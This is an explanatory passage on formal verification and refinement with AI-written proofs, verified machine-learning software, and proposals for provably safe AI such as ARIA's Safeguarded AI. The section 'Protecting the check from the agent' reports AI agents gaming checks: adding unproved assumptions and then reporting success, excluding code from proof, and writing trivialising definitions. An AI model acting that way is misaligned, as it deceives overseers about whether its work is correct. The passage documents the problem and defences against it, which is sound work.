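In the Paris metro projects, automatic provers left little of the proof work to people. Abrial estimated that Météor's interactive proofs took about seven person-months. Proving deeper theorems about more intricate code has taken far more work. The best-known case is seL4, an operating-system kernel, which controls the hardware and keeps other programs apart. Its developers used the proof assistant Isabelle to show that 8,700 lines of C refine a more detailed executable specification, which in turn refines an abstract one. According to Donaldson (2026), the refinement proofs run to about 165,000 lines, or 19 for each line of C. *Towards Real-World Industrial-Scale Verification* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) puts the original proof effort at about 20 person-years.

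The ratio for CompCert, a C compiler proved correct in the proof assistant Rocq, is lower, at about 32,000 lines of proof for 6,000 lines of compiler. Donaldson also cites a study of seL4 and other large Isabelle developments, which suggests that the length of a proof grows with the square of the length of the statement being proved. If so, dividing a development into small steps should reduce the total length of proof, unless the steps need many extra statements to connect them.

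Effort is also hard to predict. A small lemma may turn out to need an extra condition, which the developer then has to add to every theorem that depends on it.

Donaldson worked on formal methods for twelve years before moving to randomised testing, and has now returned to them with Keystone, a project on AI-written proofs. In Donaldson's account, formal methods had little practical impact because of four problems of scale, which AI affects differently:

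| Problem | Before recent AI | Expected effect of AI |
|---|---|---|
| Length of proofs | People had to find invariants and spell out long arguments. | Large. Models propose proofs, and a checker rejects the wrong ones. |
| Limits of automatic methods | The number of states grows exponentially with the number of components. | Small. A model cannot shrink the state space. |
| Tools for real languages | Researchers often built tools for simplified languages only. | Prototypes become much cheaper. |
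| Teams | Few people had the skills, and proof work was hard to divide. | People become productive sooner, but fewer may gain deep expertise. |

Refinement had already helped seL4's developers with the last problem. They designed a separate refinement calculus for each major step of the proof, so that several people could work on a step at once.

### The objection that programs change

DeMillo, Lipton and Perlis (1979) argued that proof could never keep up with changes to real software. "The discontinuous nature of programming sounds the death knell for verification," they wrote. They conceded that a determined researcher might verify a significant program in two or three years if it stayed the same. But people keep modifying real programs, and they saw no reason why verifying a modified program should be easier than verifying the original.

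The record of seL4 partly supports this. When its developers added one feature, a new kind of access token called a reply capability, updating the proofs took about a person-year. That is a lot of work for one feature, but only about a twentieth of the original verification effort.

How much work a change requires depends on where it falls in the chain of refinements. Replacing the number pool's array with another data structure means redoing only the last refinement. Recording who holds each number would change the abstract machine, which could invalidate every proof below it and the proofs of components that import the pool. Adding a kernel feature also changes the abstract level, so it can invalidate proofs in the same way.

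Automatic provers can rerun proofs when code changes. On iFACTS, the tools reran more than 150,000 proofs in under 15 minutes, although these showed only the absence of run-time errors. For richer properties, automatic provers can be unstable. Donaldson reports that renaming a variable or reordering assertions may make a proof fail. At Amazon, code that Dafny had verified stopped verifying after small, apparently unrelated edits, and these failures delayed deployments of one proved system.

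Donaldson himself replies that language models are becoming good at repairing proofs. If they can update proofs as the code changes, the 1979 argument becomes much weaker.

Mandiga and Li (2026), in *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, tested how often rewriting a program breaks its proof. They rewrote small Lean programs in 458 ways, used Lean to prove that each new version behaved exactly like the old one, and then checked whether the old proof still worked. When a rewrite moved code into a helper function, proofs by three specialised models still worked in only 13% to 27% of cases, and reference proofs written by people in 4%. But changing a single identifier repaired 58 of 85 eligible failures among the models' proofs and 51 of 54 among the reference proofs.

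This is the easiest kind of maintenance, because the programs were short and their behaviour never changed. Adding a feature like seL4's reply capabilities requires new invariants as well as new names.

### Refinement laws with a model making the choices

In the refinement calculus, a language model can choose the invariants, guards and expressions at little risk, because a bad suggestion fails its side condition and wastes only time. In a system presented at the programming languages conference POPL in 2025, a language model applies Morgan's refinement laws to software, and automatic provers check the side conditions.

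Li, Mandell and Pan (2026), in *Formally-Verifiable and Human-Interpretable RTL Generation with LLM-Guided Stepwise Refinement*, extended the idea to digital circuits. A circuit may run forever, so they added two conditions to Morgan's specification statement, one that must hold throughout the run and one assumed of the circuit's surroundings. Their calculus has 26 core laws. For each fragment that is still open, the software prompts the model with a specific question, such as which invariant to use, but never lets it edit the program. The software then selects the matching law and sends the side conditions to Dafny.

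One example is a circuit that finds the greatest common divisor of two positive numbers in registers a and b. The specification requires that this divisor stay the same on every clock cycle. To ensure progress, the model first proposed that a + b should decrease on every cycle. Dafny found a counterexample, a = b. Both registers then hold the divisor itself, and no two positive numbers with a smaller sum have the same greatest common divisor. This step was a miracle in Morgan's sense, and on paper a developer might have carried on for several steps before noticing. The software backtracked, and the model then split the task into three cases. If a is larger, the circuit subtracts b from a. If b is larger, it subtracts a from b. If they are equal, it leaves both unchanged. Only the two subtractions now have to reduce a + b, and Dafny proved that each of them does so and preserves the divisor.

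Li and colleagues used 236 published design problems and judged 26 of them defective. This is how many of the other 210 designs passed their tests, for methods that could not see the tests in advance:

| Method | Gemini 3.8 Flash | Gemini 4 Argon |
|---|---|---|
| One request to the model | 198 | 200 |
| Several agents that write their own tests | 203 | 202 |
| Stepwise refinement | 202 | 201 |

Refinement did not produce more designs that pass the tests, but it provides a proof that each design meets its specification, which passing the tests does not establish. Li and colleagues cite a study in which 44.2% of generated designs that passed every test in one benchmark failed formal verification.

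In nine of the defective problems, the tests contradicted the written description. Agents that could see the tests passed up to eight of the nine by following the tests instead of the description. No design derived from the description by refinement passed. But refinement keeps a design faithful to the description only if the specification is right. A language model translates the description into the specification, and the automatic checks on that translation cannot resolve every ambiguity, so an engineer still has to review it.

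### Event-B models from written requirements

Event-B Agent goes further and builds a whole chain of models from requirements in ordinary language. It plans the refinements, then writes one model at a time. If a proof obligation fails, it may repair the model, the proof or both. Wang and colleagues tested it with GPT-5 on 27 systems, which averaged about 180 obligations each. It discharged 97.86% of them and took about 74 minutes per system.

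They also ran it without refinement, so it had to write the complete model at once. In the table, a requirement counts as fulfilled if it appears in the model and all its obligations are discharged.

| Systems (nine in each group) | Requirements fulfilled without refinement | Requirements fulfilled with refinement | Refinement obligations discharged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple (3–8 requirements) | 96% | 94% | 100% |
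| Medium (9–13) | 89% | 93% | 96% |
| Complex (14–24) | 75% | 94% | 82% |

Refinement made a large difference for the complex systems but no useful difference for the simple ones. The 94% score for the complex systems may be too high, though, because it assumes that a requirement proved in an early model remains true in later ones. That is certain only if the refinement itself is proved, and 18% of the refinement obligations for these systems remained unproved.

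Several of the same researchers later found a more serious weakness. *Formal Model Construction Guided by Model-Based Proof Sketches* (Wang, Zuo and colleagues, 2026) compared the generated models with runs of correct reference models, this time using GPT 5.4 mini. Event-B Agent fulfilled 94% of the requirements but scored only 0.487 out of 1 for matching the expected runs. A basic agent that ignored proof obligations fulfilled 78% and scored 0.629.

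A model of selection sort shows how this can happen. One event was meant to move the smallest remaining element to the front of the unsorted part. Event-B Agent could not prove that the event preserved an invariant, so it strengthened the guard until the proof succeeded. The event could then occur only if the smallest element was already at the front. For most arrays the model got stuck, and it satisfied its invariants because it did nothing that could break them.

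The newer method, ProGS, arranges the events in a tree of cases and requires the cases below each branch to cover everything the branch allows. This requirement resembles Dijkstra's rule that at least one guard of a conditional must be true. ProGS met slightly fewer requirements (90%) but scored 0.697 on the expected runs.

### Proofs for larger systems

For seL4, Zhang and colleagues trained a seven-billion-parameter model, small enough for a company to run on its own computers. Given a theorem and the relevant definitions and lemmas, it writes the whole proof in one attempt. Isabelle accepted its proofs for 51.67% of 660 seL4 theorems excluded from the training data. The best earlier result was GPT-4's 27.06%, on a different set of 340 theorems.

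The original developers had already worked out which theorems and lemmas the proof needed, and the model only had to write their proofs, so proving half of the theorems does not amount to doing half of the 20 person-years of work. The model is also so small that the result gives little evidence of what the strongest models could do.

TLAPS-Bench leaves more to the AI, which receives a TLA+ specification and a property and has to find the invariants itself. Cheng and colleagues gave each model three attempts at 70 properties chosen for their difficulty. GPT-6.1 Sol proved 31, GPT-6 Astra 30 and GPT-5.6 Terra 15. Sol proved all 15 properties of one cache protocol, but none of the 18 for ZooKeeper, a service that coordinates distributed programs.

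Two of the ZooKeeper properties concern leader election. Terra wrote about 13,000 lines of intermediate proof but proved neither. Astra proved both by treating recorded votes and acknowledgements still in transit alike, as claims of support for a leader. This abstraction let one argument cover many different actions.

Only one of the 70 properties is a refinement theorem, which states that a cache design called Wildfire implements an abstract model of memory. No AI model proved it. In the best attempt, Sol handled runs in which no processor requests anything from memory, but it could not find the invariants that relate the values the cache returns to the abstract model. One hard theorem is weak evidence about refinement in general, but people also find these invariants, called gluing invariants, the difficult part of refinement.

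*Vero* (Ye, Lou and colleagues, 2026) requires agents to write both the code and its proof. It adapts 43 software projects to Lean, with 2,705 specifications in total. Within 90 minutes per project, GPT-5.5 at its highest effort setting completed 27 projects, and Claude Opus 4.8 completed eight. GPT-5.5 met 87.3% of the specifications, so most of its unfinished projects were partly proved. The unmet specifications in a project typically depended on the same few invariants, which the agent never found. These models are older than the GPT-6 models in TLAPS-Bench, so newer ones may well do better.

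### Security software written by agents in SPARK

Philipp (2026), in *The Prover Is the Judge*, describes the fullest trial in a company so far. At the German firm secunet, AI agents wrote and verified security software in SPARK, the language of the Praxis projects. Philipp switched from GPT-5.5 to Claude Opus 4.8, mainly to save money, and saw no change in quality. For each package, the agent wrote tests, contracts, code and loop invariants, then ran the tests and the SPARK prover and used the error messages to repair its work. A human supervisor chose between designs and reviewed specifications, but wrote no code, contracts or proof steps for the agents.

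The agents also kept a file of instructions for writing provable SPARK, which they updated after each project. They wrote proofs in Isabelle for a few obligations that the automatic solvers could not handle.

The prover discharged 49,280 obligations for about 78,000 lines of code:

| Software | What the proofs establish | Obligations |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptographic library | For hash functions, AES encryption and X25519 key exchange, the correct result; for the post-quantum schemes, mainly no run-time errors | 34,820 |
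| TLS 1.3 and a messaging client | No run-time errors | 3,496 |
| Certificate authority | Correct parsing of messages; otherwise no run-time errors | 2,696 |
| IKEv2, for virtual private networks | No run-time errors | 2,039 |
| SSH connections | No run-time errors | 1,190 |
| Hash map, written by people | Correct results | 5,039 |

About a tenth of the obligations therefore belong to code that the agents did not write. No protocol has a proof that it is secure, or even that it follows its standard.

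Philipp estimates that supervising the agents took 20 to 40 times less human time than verification by hand, based on a single comparison that Philipp calls illustrative. A junior SPARK developer had needed about six weeks, or 240 hours, to write a comparable implementation of the encryption scheme FrodoKEM and prove that it has no run-time errors. The agents needed about six hours of supervision, or 40 times less. The factor falls to about 20 when time for review and for preparing the instructions is included. An experienced developer might have narrowed the gap, and the comparison does not cover proofs that the results are correct, which usually take more work. FrodoKEM, another encryption scheme and the SSH prototype together took about 16 hours of supervision and €150 in model fees.

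Two serious faults passed every proof. One of them was in FrodoKEM, where the agent encoded two bits of the message in each coefficient, which is correct only for the smallest version of the scheme. The official test values for the larger versions revealed the mistake, but those for the smallest version did not.

The other fault was in SSH, where both sides compute encryption keys by hashing four items in a fixed order. The agent swapped two of them:

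```
standard      hash( K, H, X, session_id )
agent's code  hash( K, X, H, session_id )
```

The connection appeared to start normally because the opening exchange does not use these keys. The first encrypted message then failed against OpenSSH, a widely used independent implementation.

In both cases the agents had proved only the absence of run-time errors. A correct formal specification of the results would have exposed the faults, but an agent that misreads a standard can put the same mistake into the specification, the code and the tests. Philipp therefore relies on official test values and other people's implementations, and suggests that standards bodies publish formal specifications. Philipp used separate measuring tools to check whether running time reveals a secret key.

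### Protecting the check from the agent

Agents sometimes made a check easier to pass instead of fixing the code. Early in Philipp's project, an agent told the prover to assume facts that it had failed to prove, and then reported success. A reviewer noticed, and Philipp prohibited this in the instructions. Later the agent excluded code from proof in many places. A complete ban on exclusions was impractical because some code, such as code for network connections, has to stay outside SPARK, so limiting exclusions also depends on human review.

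Benchmarks can apply stricter checks. In TLAPS-Bench, the specification and the property are read-only, agents cannot add assumptions, and every lemma that a proof uses must also be proved. The final check runs in a fresh environment with unmodified tools. Vero copies only the permitted parts of an agent's work into a clean project, rejects unapproved axioms, and uses another model to look for definitions that make a proof trivial. Of the specifications that GPT-5.5 failed to meet, 14% failed because the grader rejected the proof as cheating.

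*Inductive Deductive Synthesis* (Agarwal, Krentsel and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect of a script that checked each of its system's results for missing proofs, extra assumptions and trivial solutions. With the script, 20 of 21 runs ended in a genuine proof. Without it, only seven did, while nine had missing proofs or extra assumptions and five had trivial solutions.

A protected specification can still be wrong. While preparing TLAPS-Bench, Cheng and colleagues found 46 problems in the specifications. One problem, in a specification for the database MongoDB, let a transaction read data from two different moments through two routers. Earlier model checking had missed this because it used only one router. Both benchmarks therefore let agents show that a task is faulty, with a counterexample in TLAPS-Bench and a formal proof in Vero.

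### Whether AI favours refinement

Agarwal and colleagues provide the most direct evidence for developing code and proof together. Their agents built distributed key-value stores from seven specifications of what users may observe. An agent starts with a partial Rocq program that has placeholders for missing code and proofs. Rocq checks the file after every step. When an agent gets stuck, another suggests helper lemmas or a new design.

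The unfinished files resemble derivations in Morgan's calculus and share their main weakness. Rocq accepts a false lemma with a placeholder for its proof, just as the calculus accepts a miracle, and the agent may discover the problem only when it tries to prove the lemma.

The system completed all seven specifications, averaging about 6.9 hours and $106 each. With the same instructions and budget, Codex with GPT-5.4 and Claude Code with Opus 4.6 completed two each. Both tended to write the implementation first and leave the proof until the end. The system also runs several agents in parallel and keeps a record of failed designs, which may explain part of the gap.

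Vero's results are less favourable. Its agents either wrote the code themselves and proved it or received finished code to prove. Of 172 pairs of a project and an agent, 13 succeeded only when the agent wrote the code and 17 only when it received finished code. Writing the code helped in five cases, where the agent replaced a difficult algorithm with a simpler, slower one and proved all 250 specifications, compared with 201 for the original code. Usually, however, agents settled on an implementation in the first half of the run and spent the rest extending the proof. They rarely changed the code when a proof got stuck, so they gave up the main advantage of constructing code and proof together.

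Proving finished code is becoming easier. Agarwal and colleagues' system completed 838 of 849 proof tasks on existing programs from verified Rust software, which people had designed with proof in mind. It completed 39 of 60 tasks in VerKer, a set drawn from the Linux kernel, although the language and the prover also differed.

AI will probably make proof after the fact the normal choice for existing software, since deriving a program would mean writing it again. For a small new component, it may hardly matter whether the proof is developed with the program or afterwards. Event-B Agent gained nothing from refinement on simple systems, and an agent loses little work if it discards a short program and starts again.

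The case for refinement is stronger for large new designs. Event-B Agent benefited from refinement on such designs, and agents in TLAPS-Bench most needed to break proofs into parts on them. In 537 failed TLAPS-Bench attempts, an agent had given an entire theorem to the automatic provers without dividing it. Refinement forces this division and can reveal a bad design before anyone builds on it. AI also takes over much of the tedious work that refinement has traditionally required, such as copying long formulas and proving hundreds of small steps.

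With either approach, people still have to write the specification, which now takes up a larger share of the work. An expert spent a few days writing six of the seven specifications for the key-value stores, and the agents then needed about seven hours for each proved implementation.

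## Whether AI systems themselves can be built by proved steps

The programs that train and run a neural network are ordinary software that computes mathematical functions a developer can specify exactly. But the behaviour the network learns comes from data and usually has no specification. A developer can still leave the network unproved and prove that the system around it stays safe whatever the network does.

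### The software that trains a network

A network's output depends on adjustable numbers called weights. Training changes them in small steps to reduce the loss, a number that measures the network's error. Each step needs the gradient, which gives the effect of each weight on the loss. Programmers can easily overlook a wrong gradient because noisy data or a badly chosen model can also make training stall.

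Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, used an early version of Lean to build Certigrad, a system that computes gradients. Many models make random choices as they run, so one run gives only a sample of the gradient. Certigrad's main theorem is that these samples are right on average:

average of the computed gradients = gradient of the average loss

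The team started the proof as soon as they had a specification. Their first program simply returned zero, and the failing proof guided them to the right code. They illustrate this with the function log(1 + eˣ). If a programmer gives its gradient as 1/(1 + eˣ), the proof gets stuck at

1/(1 + eˣ) = eˣ/(1 + eˣ).

This is false in general, and the right-hand side is the code the programmer should have written.

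The team then wrote a faster version that stores intermediate results and, as a refinement step, proved it equivalent to the simple one. The proof revealed two mistakes in a short piece of code. Proving the simple version had already exposed missing preconditions in the specification, such as that every node of the model needs a unique name.

On a small image model, Certigrad took 7% longer than Google's TensorFlow for each pass through the data. However, its theorem is about real numbers, while the running program uses floating-point numbers and an unproved library for matrix arithmetic. The theorem also doesn't guarantee that the trained model will perform well.

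*TorchLean* (2026) describes a newer system in Lean 4 with an interface like that of the machine-learning library PyTorch. The system translates each network into a graph of operations with an exact meaning, and uses the same graph to run the network and to prove things about it. This prevents a valid proof from covering a slightly different network from the one that runs, for instance one that pads its input differently.

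### Compilers that already work by refinement

An AI compiler turns the description of a neural network into instructions for a particular chip. Many use MLIR, a toolkit for translating programs through several intermediate languages. Absar (2026) points out in *Reading AI Model Compilation in MLIR Through the Lens of Formal Theories* that this process has the structure of the refinement calculus.

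MLIR's matrix multiplication operation serves as the specification. It defines the product but leaves open the order of the additions, the loops and the layout in memory. One later step divides a large loop into smaller ones, and another assigns the data to memory. Each step settles a separate choice, and because refinement is transitive, the machine code should still compute the product.

Rounding can break the chain. The 8-bit number format E4M3FNUZ keeps only four significant binary digits, so between 16 and 32 it can represent only even numbers. The sum 16 + 1 lies halfway between two of these and rounds to 16. This makes the order of additions matter:

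```
(16 + 1) + 1  =  16 + 1  =  16
16 + (1 + 1)  =  16 + 2  =  18
```

If the specification fixes the order of additions in a sum, a compiler that changes that order has not refined the program. MLIR lets programmers mark a sum as safe to reorder, which weakens the specification so that the result of either order is correct.

MLIR transforms programs in steps, as refinement does, but without proving each step correct. According to Absar, MLIR checks types and structure automatically, but the argument that each step preserves the program's meaning exists only in C++ code and tests.

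Some researchers prove the compiled code correct instead. TensorLean, from Columbia University and the security company CertiK, verifies GPU kernels, the small programs that do a network's arithmetic on graphics processors. Sutter (2026) reports in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean* that it proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and exposed 38 bugs.

### Keystone and the server that runs a language model

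Keystone, a project at Imperial College London and EPFL, aims to prove the correctness of software that serves large language models to many users at once. Donaldson notes that this software has an unusually clean specification for its size. A transformer, the usual kind of language model, computes the next token (a word or part of one) as a mathematical function of its weights and the preceding tokens. Keystone aims to prove that a fast server refines this function.

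A simple program would process the whole text again for every new token. Fast servers avoid this by caching intermediate results. Those for position i depend only on the tokens up to i, so they never change as the text grows. Donaldson lists three further optimisations that the proof has to cover:

- Paged attention stores the cache in scattered blocks of memory and uses a table to find them.
- Prefix caching lets requests that begin with the same text share cached results.
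- Continuous batching processes many requests together, and lets them join or leave at any step.

A gluing invariant for such a server could be that, for every request and every position i, the table leads to the results that the simple program would compute from that request's first i tokens. Sharing preserves the invariant only if the two requests have the same first i tokens. If the server compares short codes computed from the texts instead of the texts themselves, two different texts may have the same code, and one user's answer could then depend on another user's text. The developer would find this error when trying to prove that the texts are equal.

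Rounding and timing complicate the specification. Processing more requests together can change the order of additions, which can change the rounded result, and the specification has to either fix the order or allow small differences. A fast reply may also reveal that someone else recently sent the same opening text. The function a transformer computes does not include timing, so refining it would not prevent this leak. Keystone has just begun and has no proved server yet.

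Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) describes a different kind of proof, in which a provider commits to a particular model and then attaches to each response cryptographic evidence that the model produced it. This lets users detect a substituted model. Keystone's proof would cover every request in advance, but would not show users which model a company is running.

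### Why training is not refinement

A server proved correct may still run a network that behaves badly. Developing the network's behaviour by refinement would require a specification to start from, steps that preserve it, and parts that can be replaced separately. Ordinary training provides none of these, as a very small network can show.

Suppose a network controls a train approaching the end of a track. The brakes reduce its speed by b = 1 m/s every second, so a train moving at speed v needs v²/(2b) metres to stop. At 20 m/s, this is 200 m. The network has one weight, w, and outputs the speed w · d when d metres of track remain. With w = 0.1, every speed it outputs on the last 200 m lets the train stop in time.

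A training example records a good driver going at a safe 8 m/s with 50 m left. At that distance, the network outputs 50w = 5 m/s. The loss is the squared error, (50w − 8)² = 9, and its gradient is 2 · 50 · (5 − 8) = −300. With a step size of 0.0001, training raises w by 0.03.

| | Before (w = 0.1) | After (w = 0.13) |
|---|---|---|
| Proposed speed at 50 m | 5 m/s | 6.5 m/s |
| Loss | 9 | 2.25 |
| Proposed speed at 200 m | 20 m/s | 26 m/s |
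| Distance needed to stop from there | 200 m | 338 m |

The step reduced the loss but broke the braking rule. The loss could not prevent this because it measures only the error at 50 m. It is a poor substitute for a specification because it does not constrain the network's output at any other distance. A gradient step does not even guarantee a lower loss. With a step size of 0.0005, w would rise to 0.25 and the loss to 20.25.

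The parts of a network do not compose either. Suppose two networks each multiply d by two weights, the first by 0.05 and then 2, the second by 0.1 and then 1. Both output 0.1 · d. But if a developer replaces the 0.05 in the first network with the 0.1 from the second, the first network outputs 0.2 · d, or 40 m/s at 200 m. The individual weights have no specifications, so the developer has nothing to check a replacement against.

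A developer could accept a training step only if a verifier proves that the network still obeys a braking rule. Training would then be a chain of proved steps, at least for that rule. This requires a rule that someone can state and a verifier that can check the whole network after every step.

### Rules that hold for every weight

Building the rule into the network is often easier. If the train's network ends by taking the smaller of w · d and √(2bd), its proposals satisfy the braking rule for every w, so training can change w without affecting the proof. In refinement terms, the specification leaves the choice of weights open.

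*Pinet* (Grontas, Terpin and colleagues, 2025) generalises this by adding a final layer that moves the network's output to the nearest point satisfying a set of constraints. The constraints must be convex, meaning any point between two permitted points is also permitted. Training takes this layer into account, so the network learns to give good answers within the constraints. The paper applies the method to optimisation problems and to planning the paths of several vehicles, and reports training networks much faster than earlier learning methods did.

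The layer finds the nearest point by repeated approximation, so the output satisfies the constraints only up to a small error. The larger limitation is that someone has to write the constraints as formulas about the output. This works for speeds and forces, but nobody has a formula that separates helpful text from harmful text.

### A network inside a proved controller

The braking rule can also go into a separate program that checks each of the network's proposals, and the network can then be of any kind. The controller decides every T seconds and maintains the invariant v²/(2b) ≤ d, which means the train can still stop in time.

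Checking the proposed speed against d is not quite enough. At 20 m/s with 200 m left, the stopping distance fits exactly. But if the train holds that speed for one second, only 180 m remain and it still needs 200 m. The guard must therefore use the track that will remain at the next decision:

```
p := any speed;                      (the network's proposal)
m := the larger of v and p;
if   m²/(2b) ≤ d − m·T  →  drive for T seconds, never faster than m
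[]   m²/(2b) > d − m·T  →  brake for T seconds
fi
```

Both branches preserve the invariant. If the train drives on, it ends the cycle at speed m or less with at least d − m · T metres left, and the guard ensures that it can stop within that distance. If it brakes, each metre travelled shortens both the stopping distance and the distance left by a metre, so it can still stop within the distance left.

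The table shows the controller's decisions for T = 1 second, with the train moving at 15 m/s and 200 m left:

| Proposal | m | Distance needed to stop from m | Track left after one second | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m/s | 15 m/s | 112.5 m | 185 m | drive |
| 19 m/s | 19 m/s | 180.5 m | 181 m | drive |
| 20 m/s | 20 m/s | 200 m | 180 m | brake |
| 300 m/s | 300 m/s | 45,000 m | none | brake |

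The proof covers every value of p, so it uses no facts about the network. The network's specification statement is p : [true, true], which means it must finish and may change only p. Any network that meets this specification is a correct refinement, so developers can retrain or replace it without a new proof.

A network might never return an output, so the controller needs a timer that applies the brakes if none arrives in time. The network might also overwrite the guard or the sensor readings, which the frame forbids. A proved kernel such as seL4 can prevent this by isolating the network's memory.

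The proof also depends on a model of the world in which the brakes achieve at least b, d is correct, and the track is clear. If the rails are wet and the brakes achieve only 0.8 m/s², a train that starts braking at 20 m/s with 200 m left will reach the end of the track at about 9 m/s. Engineers can assume weaker brakes, but this slows the train. With b = 0.5, the highest speed the guard allows at 200 m falls from about 19 m/s to 13.7 m/s.

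Errors in the model matter more when a network optimises against it. A network trained for punctuality will propose the highest speed the guard accepts, so even a small overestimate of braking power becomes dangerous on every trip. A cautious driver rarely uses the whole permitted distance, which leaves some margin for such errors.

The guard doesn't make the network useful, either. If the network always proposes 300 m/s, the train stops and never moves again. Safety here also depends on the train having a safe state it can always reach, as in the railway projects.

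### The case for guaranteed safe AI

Tegmark and Omohundro (2023), in *Provably Safe Systems*, propose similar guarantees for AI more capable than people. They argue that building AI that provably meets human requirements is the only way to guarantee control of such systems. They propose training neural networks, then using AI tools to extract what the networks have learned and rewrite it as ordinary programs with proofs. Hardware would run only code that has a valid proof.

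Extracting a program from a trained network would solve the problem of learned behaviour by replacing the network with code that can be proved correct. In *Opening the AI Black Box* (2024), Michaud, Tegmark and colleagues extracted working Python programs from small networks for 32 of 62 algorithmic tasks. But tasks like adding binary numbers already have exact specifications, which most uses of language models lack.

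Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI*, describe a broader family of approaches with three components, all of which appear in the train example:

| Component | Purpose | Train example |
|---|---|---|
| World model | Describes how the AI's actions affect its surroundings | The equations of motion, with b and d |
| Safety specification | Defines which effects are acceptable | The train never passes the end of the track |
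| Verifier | Checks a proof that the AI meets the specification in the world model | A program that checks the proof of the invariant |

The guarantee may be an upper bound on the probability of harm rather than a certainty that no harm will occur. The system may also contain an unproved network, as long as the proof covers the whole system.

### Objections about the world model and the specification

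Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, argues that proofs are about symbols, so a proof about the physical world is only as good as the model connecting the symbols to the world. Dickson expects no adequate model for the threats people fear most. For example, proving that a machine will never make a dangerous DNA sequence would require predicting how any sequence affects the human body. Even a good model needs accurate measurements of the starting conditions. Physical devices also change, so someone would have to keep inspecting them to make sure the proofs still apply. Dickson doubts that AI will remove these obstacles before dangerous systems arrive.

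The other main objection is that some requirements are hard to specify. Seshia, Sadigh and Sastry, in *Toward Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2022), note that even recognising a pedestrian is hard to specify, because no formula defines which images show one. They suggest specifying the whole system instead, for example by requiring a car to keep a minimum distance from other objects. The specification for the guarded train likewise covers the train's motion rather than the network's judgement. This approach works when harm has a simple physical description. "Do not manipulate the user" has no such description, and a system that acts mainly by talking to people has no equivalent of the stopping distance.

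Supporters reply that the model need not be exact. In *Safeguarded AI*, the 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann proposes models that represent uncertainty explicitly, even where nobody can assign probabilities. A specification could limit the probability of harm compared with doing nothing. While the system runs, a monitor would check whether observations still agree with the model. On the train, the monitor could measure actual braking and reduce b in wet weather.

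This is a good reply for brakes, which engineers can measure and model pessimistically. It is weaker for biology or persuasion. A model that allowed for everything unknown about the human body would have to reject nearly every new DNA sequence, and a less cautious model might miss a dangerous one. A monitor may also detect the mismatch between the model and reality only after the harm has occurred.

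The best practical evidence for the approach comes from software. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which testers repeatedly attacked real systems, such as a manned helicopter, and formally verified components, including seL4, withstood the attacks. This shows that proof can protect a machine's software from attackers, but it doesn't answer Dickson's objection, because software can be modelled far more exactly than a human body.

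### ARIA's Safeguarded AI programme

Britain's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) has committed £59 million to Safeguarded AI, the programme Ammann describes. It began in 2024 under David Dalrymple and is due to end in late 2027. ARIA originally planned to demonstrate a "gatekeeper" that would let an AI system act in a safety-critical setting only with mathematical guarantees, with applications including energy networks and clinical trials. It also hoped to build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind such gatekeepers.

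In November 2025, ARIA cancelled an £18 million strand that would have developed specialised machine learning for the gatekeeper. The money went to tools for writing and checking models, specifications and proofs. In ARIA's interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that general models had improved faster than expected and would probably acquire many of the necessary skills anyway. Ammann, the current programme director, says the plan also changed because timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely.

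The programme now concentrates on ordinary software, starting with cybersecurity. Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a verified firewall between parts of critical infrastructure, such as power grids. ARIA's *Funding opportunities* lists a £20 million call for security software, and Innovate UK Business Connect's *ARIA* puts the awards at £2.5–3.5 million per team. The teams use AI to write software with machine-checked proofs of its main security properties. They work in eight-week cycles, and a separate team attacks the results, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. The cybersecurity call funded Keystone.

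Work on AI controllers continues on a smaller scale. ARIA's *Funded projects* includes an active Oxford project on certifying AI agents that act in the world, although several other theory projects have closed. Ammann still plans for systems in which a main controller, a monitor and a backup controller would be certified together. The guarded train has this structure, with the network as the main controller, the guard as the monitor and the brakes as the backup.

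Tegmark's foundation is also working on ordinary software. His 2026 slides for the foundation show tools for planning and displaying proofs about libsignal, the encryption library of the messaging service Signal. Projects like this can make the software around AI safer without modeling a human body or defining manipulation. They avoid Dickson's objection, so they do not test whether anyone can overcome it.
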